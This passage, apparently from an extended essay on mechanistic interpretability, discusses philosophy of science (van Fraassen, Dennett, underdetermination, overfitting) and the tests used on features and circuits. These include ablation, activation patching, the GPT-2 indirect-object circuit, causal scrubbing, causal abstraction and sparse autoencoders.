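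### What a good fit is evidence of

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen doubted that science needs to find hidden mechanisms and argued that it aims at *empirical adequacy*, which means getting everything observable right. Scientists can use a theory about electrons without believing in electrons. Hilary Putnam had argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the theories they keep have succeeded. His answer explains why current theories fit the old evidence, but not why they go on to fit new evidence.

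For van Fraassen, an empirically adequate theory has to be right about all observable events, including future ones and ones that nobody ever checks. This is a stricter standard than the good fit that satisfies some interpretability researchers. The claim that a circuit is empirically adequate therefore covers far more than the prompts in its test set. His distinction between observable and unobservable things also applies awkwardly here, because every number in a network is observable, yet we can't directly read off whether a direction in activation space is a unit of the network's computation, or what it represents.

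Several theories may fit the same evidence perfectly, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. For example, if we double every weight leading into a ReLU neuron, along with its constant, and halve every weight leading out, the outputs stay the same, since ReLU(2z)/2 = ReLU(z) for every z. No experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the new network from the original. Pierre Duhem made the related point that a failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions, and scientists can choose which to give up. If removing a supposed circuit doesn't change a model's behaviour, researchers can abandon the circuit or decide that another part of the network took over.

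Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin (1991) thought philosophers made too much of underdetermination, because better instruments may produce evidence that distinguishes two theories that fit today's evidence equally well. The ReLU example supports them, since anyone with the model's files can look up its weights. Agreement between methods also helps. Jean Perrin persuaded many physicists that atoms exist by showing that about a dozen methods, based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of small particles and the blue of the sky, gave similar estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. But two researchers who agree about every weight can still divide the network into different parts.

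Most scientists are more impressed when a theory predicts new data than when someone builds it to fit old data, which philosophers call *accommodation*. This is puzzling, because the theory and the data may be exactly the same in both cases. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference by the danger of overfitting, or fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Statisticians often guard against it with a rule due to Hirotugu Akaike:

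score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

A higher log-likelihood means a better fit. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −9, and a wiggly curve with six has −7. The curve fits better, but subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives the line −11 and the curve −13, so we should expect the line to do better on new data. When we don't know how someone arrived at a theory, a successful prediction is evidence that they didn't overfit. If we know that they guarded against overfitting properly, Hitchcock and Sober see nothing wrong with accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already in hand.

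Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that scientists who already have a hypothesis may be tempted to bend new data towards it. In interpretability, researchers might be tempted to choose test prompts on which a circuit is likely to work.

Avoiding overfitting doesn't guarantee a good explanation, either. Del Giudice (2024) warns of a "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy", in which researchers use models optimised for prediction to explain things. Such models are often deliberately biased to prevent overfitting. The sparsity penalty in an SAE similarly biases its coefficients. Suppose an activation is exactly 3 times a dictionary direction. If the SAE gives that direction a coefficient c, its loss is (3 − c)² + αc, where α is the strength of the penalty. This is smallest at c = 3 − α/2, so with α = 1 the SAE's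 optimal coefficient is 2.5, although the correct one is 3.

Dennett is less sceptical than van Fraassen about what fit shows. He imagines a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots misprinted. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "five bars" with a list of the misprints takes fewer bits, as long as there aren't too many misprints. Giving the position of one dot takes about 10 bits, so nine misprints take about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a simple list would take over 2,000 bits, but an efficient code still needs only about 730 plus the description of the bars. If half are wrong, no code saves anything on average. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has found that description.

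Two people can also use different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and makes many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call either one wrong. An imperfect circuit can therefore be real by his criterion.

It may also be too permissive. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, notes that data contain many patterns and asks how we can tell which of them are evidence of something in the world. People easily find spurious ones. For example, the Santa Fe Institute cites researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, suggests a stricter criterion that a short program should be enough to translate the system's states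 into the pattern. Otherwise, a ticking clock could count as playing chess, given a long enough table for converting ticks into moves, even though all the chess would be in the table.

### How philosophers of interpretability apply this

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine several of these ideas. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four criteria:

- It is about the network itself, rather than the larger software system around it.
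- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It gives a chain of causes from input to output, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

The second criterion is the hardest to check for a latent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend it by applying Putnam's argument twice. First, networks succeed on new inputs, which would be a miracle if they hadn't learned some real structure. Second, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, including under interventions, it would be a miracle if it didn't roughly match that structure. They conclude that we should believe in features, and that each network has a unique ideal explanation to aim for.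 They add that the statistical tests researchers use may be much too weak to support such a conclusion.

Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), makes the argument seem weaker. It begins with two teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. At least one was wrong, so an explanation can pass respectable tests without being true. The argument is strongest when an explanation succeeds where its rivals would fail, which researchers can't know without considering those rivals.

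To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of virtues. One is success on new data, especially data that researchers sought out in an attempt to refute the explanation. Another, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

This has the same form as Akaike's score but uses a more general measure of complexity. They worry that SAEs do badly by this measure, because some latents have little effect on the model's output and because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. The weakness of circuits is that researchers usually explain one task at a time, with few general principles about which circuits to expect or how they fit together.

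Complexity also has to include the size of the dictionary. An SAE with a separate latent for every activation in its sample could reconstruct each one with a single latent, which is as sparse as possible, but it would compress nothing. Dennett makes the same point about giving every possible picture its own name, since the names would be as long as the pictures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring the total length of the description, instead of sparsity alone, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

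In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that there is a unique ideal explanation, which they call the "One True Decomposition". This assumption affects how researchers interpret *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent in a smaller SAE with several more specific ones. If there is one correct set of features, at least one of the two SAEs must have the wrong set. But biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the correct decomposition of an animal. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they help researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene, and they expect different decompositions to suit different purposes.

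This pluralism is convincing for descriptions at different levels of detail. A latent for surnames and several latents for surnames from different countries can both be useful, just as Jones's pattern and Brown's can. But it shouldn't extend to explanations that contradict each other. If one circuit diagram shows a head copying a name and another shows the same head suppressing it on the same input, researchers need an experiment to decide between them. Pluralism also doesn't justify accepting a decomposition that fails at its own purpose.

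### Does access to the weights weaken the case for autonomy?

There are good reasons to think so. Fodor's argument depends on one kind having many physical forms, but a particular trained model has only one set of weights. The model may represent a surname differently in different contexts, but interpretability researchers can inspect all of these representations. Unlike Balmer, they can see the lower level, so they can calculate exactly how far an explanation departs from the network on any input they choose.

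Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. The rules are fully known, so anyone can calculate the next state exactly. Yet people who study the game talk about larger objects, such as the glider, a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. One could even build a chess-playing computer out of such objects, on a grid of perhaps ten trillion cells. Someone who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by thinking about chess, which is vastly easier than updating every cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see neural networks in much the same way, because we know everything about the individual operations and still don't understand the whole.

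Neural networks may be messier than this. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by linguists to their critics, compares linguistic structure in language models to beliefs instead. Beliefs help us predict what people do, although a given belief may not correspond consistently to anything in the brain. The linguists think a pattern can be explanatory without mapping neatly onto any single mechanism, but they warn that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there.

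The glider shows that the two answers are compatible. It belongs to a higher-level description, but we can also derive its motion from the lower-level rule. Applying the rule four times moves the same shape one cell diagonally, so after 400 ticks it will have moved 100 cells, provided nothing gets in its way. The derivation takes a few minutes and also shows when the prediction holds. We still need higher-level descriptions when we have access to the lower level, but we have one less reason to leave them underived. Where a derivation would take too much work, researchers can at least measure the description's error and look for the conditions under which it fails.

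### What the positions jointly demand

No philosopher holds all these views, but a fitted model would satisfy most of them if it met four demands:

- It predicts results that nobody used to build it, including in cases chosen because it might fail there.
- It stays accurate when researchers intervene on the parts it describes.
- It comes with a stated range of inputs and interventions, and an estimate of the error within that range.
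- Independent methods lead to the same explanation. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same penalty share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Perrin's.

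## How are features and circuits tested?

Every test of a feature or circuit produces a score, which people often take as evidence for a stronger claim than the test supports.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder for causal claims. Their running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests.

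The weakest test is association. For example, researchers might be able to predict from the activations at one layer whether the model will refuse a prompt. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

Researchers can then intervene by replacing the activations at that layer. If the model refuses more often, they know that changing those activations affects refusal on the prompts they tried. They still don't know whether they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the change will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

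The top level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case. For example, after a model complies with a harmful prompt, researchers might ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires modeling how the parts interact. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims very hard to verify, partly because researchers also have to specify what should stay fixed.

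### Reconstruction error and explained variance

The simplest test of an SAE or transcoder is whether it reproduces the numbers it was trained on. If x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction, then

error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − mean of x‖²

explained variance = 1 − error

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5% by a measure of this kind, with an average of 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 active latents. Both numbers matter because letting more latents fire can reduce the error.

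A low reconstruction error shows that a few latents at a time can describe most of the variation in the activations. It belongs on the lowest step of the ladder, and it doesn't show that the description is the only good one or that it keeps what the network needs. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second, and the output depends only on the second. A dictionary that reconstructs the first direction perfectly and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance but loses everything that affects the output. So researchers also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions get.

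### Auto-interpretability scores

A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to label them. One model reads the passages where a latent fires most strongly and writes a description, such as "surnames". A model then uses only this description to predict where the latent will fire in new text. Researchers score the description by how well these predictions match the latent's real activations.

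Ameisen and colleagues used two related tests. In the first, a language model gets the passages that most activate each of two randomly chosen latents, then picks which latent a new passage activates. In the second, it gets two prompts that differ in one important respect and picks which one activates a given latent. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

A high score shows that a description predicts a latent's firing well enough to pass the test, but not how the latent affects the output. Joshi and colleagues note that even random structure can score well. Tests based on the strongest activations can also miss a latent's other uses. Ameisen and colleagues' graph of how the 18-layer model recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball includes a latent that responds to his name, but more strongly to the word "synergy". The passages that activate this latent most strongly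 would not have been enough to reveal its role in the graph.

### Ablation

Ablation moves up to the level of intervention. Researchers remove a component and see what happens to the output, but since later layers expect some input from that component, they have to put something in its place. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses its average output over a set of inputs.
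- Resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

Setting a component's output to zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the output's usual average. Mean ablation substitutes that average, which preserves whatever is the same across the inputs and removes what varies. However, if a head outputs +1 for half the names and −1 for the other half, its mean is 0, which later layers have never received. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* therefore recommends resampling, which substitutes the component's output on a different input. The component does produce this value, but it is unrelated to the current input.

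If replacing a component's activation changes the output, the component matters for the inputs tested and the replacement used. If the output doesn't change, the component may still matter, because another part of the network may have taken over its role.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The model assigns each possible next token a number, its logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

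Suppose the score is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Researchers rerun the corrupted prompt but replace one head's output with its output from the clean run, and the score rises to 2.0.

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) ÷ (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

So restoring this head's output alone undoes three quarters of the corruption's effect. The rest of the network doesn't necessarily account for the other quarter, because the recoveries from patching heads separately need not add up to 100%. If two heads each carry the name and either is enough, patching each one separately recovers 100%, while if the network needs both, patching either one alone may recover nothing.

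Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the behaviour survives. Corrupting either of two heads destroys the behaviour if both are needed, but does no damage if they are interchangeable. Running both tests therefore distinguishes cases that one test would confuse. Joshi and colleagues recommend this but regard it as only a step towards showing that a component is necessary, because there may be a third route to the behaviour that nobody has tested.

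### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these tests. It studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and described a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. If each head is counted once per token position, the circuit makes up 1.1% of the total.

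"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces only what one component sends directly to another. Three heads, the Name Movers, attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Four S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from John, the subject. The S-Inhibition Heads get their information from earlier heads that detect that John's name has appeared twice.

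One of the checks used the product of two of a head's weight matrices, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. Wang and colleagues applied this product to the activations at each name, then applied the matrix that turns activations into logits. For each Name Mover, the original name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names in general, although it relies on a sample of activations. Wang and colleagues didn't have time to run similar checks on the heads that detect repetition.

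They then defined three criteria for the whole circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, which they ran by mean-ablating every other head. Let F be the average amount by which the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's score.

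*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. To see why this matters, imagine a model with two separate circuits that each do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one of them gets perfect faithfulness. But if we remove that circuit from both sides, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works.

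*Minimality* requires every head v to make a difference in some situation. For each v there should be a set K such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large.

The circuit did well on minimality, since every head could change the score by at least 1% of the model's total, though 1% is a low bar. It did less well on completeness. The gap between the circuit and the model was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but when they searched for the worst set one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head was about as faithful, and the search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

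The network's redundancy explains part of this. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. The team added eight of these Backup Name Movers to the circuit. They suspect the backups exist because training randomly switched off parts of the network, which favors networks with spares.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by picking out the name that isn't repeated, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. When they added the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead. Nobody had used this behaviour to build the circuit, although they admit that someone could have found such examples without it.

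### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The 87% belongs to one particular procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two of them had used the same one. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with

logit difference recovered = circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference × 100

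and changed one choice at a time. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position rather than only those outside the circuit. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, gave a median well over 100%. In other words, the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

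The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 1.75 ÷ 2.05 = 85%. If we divide first, we get 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores. Averaging first also hides how much individual prompts vary. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples.

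*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports extreme scores for circuits of sparse features. Their faithfulness ranged from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match. Including more features moved the scores towards 1, but not steadily.

Different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues explain that zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation over sentences that all end in a name leaves that part intact and tests only how the model selects between names. A faithfulness score is still informative if researchers say which of these they are testing, and preferably report the worst cases along with the average.

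### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can check the tests themselves on networks whose circuits they already know. A tool called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are x's.

Miller and colleagues showed that even here the "true" circuit depends on the type of ablation. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems irrelevant. Zero ablation removes the information, and the program fails. Earlier researchers had used resampling to search for circuits but compared the results with the circuit found by zero ablation, so their three search methods seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues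 used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits, including planted ones. The tests check how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has parts it doesn't need. They showed that removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits made little difference to how well those circuits approximated the model.

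A method that fails on a planted circuit probably has a serious problem, but success is less informative because a trained network may be far messier than a compiled program.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test *which* parts of a network matter, but a circuit diagram usually also includes claims about what the parts compute. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing to test such claims. Researchers write their explanation as a small diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network. They then replace activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

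Redwood Research's example has an input of three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C don't matter. The test goes as follows:

1. Take an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and start from the output.
2. For each part that matters, pick another input that gives the same answer at that step. For A this could be (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also above 3.
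3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, working back to the input.
4. Give the parts that supposedly don't matter a random input.
5. Run the network with all these replacements and see how much its loss, the measure of its errors, increases.

Researchers often report the result as

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − original loss)

where the random loss comes from pairing the network's outputs with the wrong answers. If the original loss is 0.1, the random loss 2.1 and the scrubbed loss 0.5, the hypothesis recovers 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 80%.

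This can expose a wrong hypothesis. Someone who believes that A's threshold is 5 will treat 5 and 1 as interchangeable. On the input (5, 0, 4), replacing A's activation with the one it produces for 1 changes D's answer from true to false and raises the loss.

But the test only checks which inputs a part treats alike. It can't distinguish a part that represents "above 3" from one that represents "3 or below", since both divide the inputs in the same way. A vague hypothesis also has an advantage, because it permits fewer replacements. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere permits none and gets a perfect score. Redwood Research suggests starting with broad hypotheses and making them more specific while watching the score.

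### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler algorithm by making the same change to both. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c and that one internal activation, L, stores a + b.

The algorithm gives 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3). For the source input (4, 5, 6), a + b is 9. If we put this 9 into the base calculation, we get 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same in the network, we run it on the source, record the value of L, and copy that value into L during the run on the base. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis passes. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

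One success proves very little. If L stored b + c instead, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12, and if it stored a + c it would give 10 + 2 = 12. This pair of inputs can't tell the three hypotheses apart. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, however, a + b still predicts 12 while the other two predict 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and calculate

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output ÷ pairs tested

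If 90 of 100 pairs agree, the accuracy is 90%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that 100% accuracy means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and that a lower accuracy measures how well it approximates the network. Strictly, exact abstraction requires agreement on all inputs, and nobody can test every input to a language model.

A network can give the right answers and still fail some swap tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that takes two true-or-false inputs and is correct on all four combinations. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two internal variables to swap, which makes 32 tests. The network disagrees with the algorithm on six, so its accuracy is 26 ÷ 32 = 81.25%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with only two possible outputs the network and the algorithm will often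 agree by chance. Some swaps are also uninformative because they shouldn't change the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore concentrates on pairs for which the swap should change the answer.

The stored value can be spread over many neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines swaps of subspaces, which are sets of directions in the activations, and researchers can use these swaps to find such values. But the swaps also give researchers more freedom to find a match, and they can produce the predicted output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

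*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a general theory that covers activation patching and causal scrubbing. A weakness of both methods is that researchers generally judge success by the network's final output.

### The axiomatic approach

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also check the steps in between. They split the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps and define two translations, one from activations to the algorithm's symbols and one back. They then measure how often an explanation breaks each of four axioms:

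- Prefix equivalence: after running both from the start up to a given step, the translated activations match the algorithm's symbols.
- Component equivalence: given the network's actual activations before a step, the algorithm's version of that one step matches the network's.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing all the network's steps up to a given point with the algorithm's leaves the output unchanged.
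- Component replaceability: replacing only one step leaves the output unchanged.

The prefix tests are needed because small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They propose that the first layer reads the clauses and the second uses 34 neurons to try out different assignments of true and false. They compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron fires if any of a certain set of assignments makes the formula true. The more complex one uses decision trees.

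| | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the neurons' activity | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Output changed after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have chosen the simple description, although it is much worse at predicting what the neurons do.

The results also depend on the translations. To get such low error rates at the output, Palumbo and colleagues had to set the active neurons to an artificially high value. Without this, substituting the simple description changed the output for 13.5% of formulas, and substituting the decision trees changed it for 24.9%. They also tested a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated internal values as equal if they had the same effects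 later in the computation. When they instead rounded the values of one step to one decimal place, the explanation failed on almost every input.

This approach comes closer than the others to the bounded error that a derivation from the weights would give. But the bound is statistical and applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the test set. Even among those, the explanation could still fail completely on a rare input.

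### How Anthropic checked its attribution graphs

Attribution graphs describe a substitute for the network, so they need a further check. Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model and compared the effects on other latents with the influence their graphs had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs put the effects in the right order.

They also made the same changes to the substitute and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The effects diverged considerably over further layers, especially in size. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, which is worrying because they did better on reconstruction and auto-interpretability.

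In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested individual graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which together with latents for "capital" lead to "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain that answer, although the graph suggests the model also uses such a shortcut.

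The results are not always so easy to explain. Ameisen and colleagues examined how the same model adds 36 and 59. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the output was 91.

Some of the checks can't fail because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so the experiments couldn't show how a change would affect those patterns.

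Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but we can't tell from them how often the model uses those mechanisms.

### From "this matters" to "this is the mechanism"

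Most of these tests show that changing a component has some effect on a behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical examples were calling a circuit "the circuit" when nobody had shown it was unique, and using "encodes" to describe the result of a patching experiment. They attribute this to the field's immature vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

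In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on similar problems in neuroscience to set out the missing steps. They start from the premise that every result depends on how researchers measured it, as with the faithfulness scores. They then separate five questions, which we can apply to the Name Movers.

Wang and colleagues found attention heads because they looked for them, but heads may not be the right kind of object. The relevant unit might be a direction within a head or a pattern across several heads. Hu and colleagues would treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against the levels above and below.

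*Does the network use the information?* Much of the human visual system carries information about the category of an object a person sees, but only some of that information predicts how the person will categorise the object. Similarly, Mary's name may be decodable in many places where the network never uses it. Path patching showed that the Name Movers affect the output.

Ablating a head may show that it matters without showing whether it copies names or does something else that copying depends on. The effect of an ablation can also be misleading. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted the song by disturbing other regions. Networks also partly compensate for ablated heads, by an amount that varies with the input. Researchers therefore need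 experiments whose results would differ under rival accounts of what a component does. Wang and colleagues showed that the more a Name Mover head attends to a name, the more strongly it promotes that name, which supports the account that it copies names.

*How do the components depend on each other?* When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor planning area, its activity soon recovered, but it didn't recover in time when they silenced both sides. This showed that each side can restore the other. The Backup Name Movers have a similar relationship with the Name Movers, which no experiment on a single head would have revealed.

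One test is whether a finding holds in other models. An algorithm can persist across training runs and model sizes even when different heads carry it out. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads that directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. Hu and colleagues would use such a result to reconsider whether heads were the right objects to study.

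## Do sparse features describe the network or only its data?

Activations depend on both the network and the text it is processing, so an SAE's latents may describe patterns in the text that the network never uses. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this is likely whenever someone decomposes the activations of one layer in isolation. They distinguished features of the activations, which help describe the numbers at that layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

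Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but handles the two numbers independently. An SAE trained on its activations may well learn latents for different stretches of the curve. These latents would describe the activations correctly, but the network would work the same way if the points lay anywhere else.

### Colour and shape

In another of their examples, a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read the colour and the shape separately. If red, blue, square and circle each have a direction of length one, at right angles to the others, the activation for a red square is red + square.

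An SAE with four latents can reconstruct all four objects perfectly in two ways. If it has separate latents for red, blue, square and circle, each object activates two of them with coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. If it has one latent per object, only one is active at a time. The direction for red squares is then (red + square)/√2, because it must have length one, and its coefficient is √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions have zero error, but the combined latents have a lower sparsity penalty, so training produces a latent for red squares even though no later layer detects red squares. Changing the strength of the penalty probably won't help, because the combined latents would still be sparser.

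SAEs sometimes keep features separate instead of combining them. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, separate colour and shape latents would need six active entries, while latents for every pairing would need nine. Training would then favour the separate latents, even if the later layers used the pairings. The Apollo researchers argue that the sparsest description of a layer need not be the one the rest of the network uses, and that we can't determine whether it is from the layer's activations alone.

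### Ten neurons that compute x²

The other main example is an MLP that approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons. Its output is a weighted sum of the ten activations, so it depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. Changes orthogonal to that direction don't affect the output.

A version with three neurons is small enough to work through:

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 2) | first + 2 × second + 2 × third |
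|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The output weights are 1, 2 and 2, which correspond to the direction (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). But over these four inputs, the activations vary most along (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), about 36 degrees away. Someone who saw only the three columns of activations would have no reason to choose the direction that gives x².

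Here we can look up the output weights, so the Apollo researchers also consider a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. The groups overlap, so it is no longer easy to see which direction matters for which function. An SAE would probably find several directions for each function. These might look interpretable because they would fire on related inputs, but their connections to the next layer would be hard to make sense of.

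### Replies to the argument

One suggestion in the comments on the post was to intervene on a latent and see whether the output changes, since a pattern that the network ignores should have no effect. The Apollo researchers agreed that this gives some evidence, but a direction that is merely close to the one the network uses will also have an effect. For example, adding the red-square latent would change how the network handles both colour and shape.

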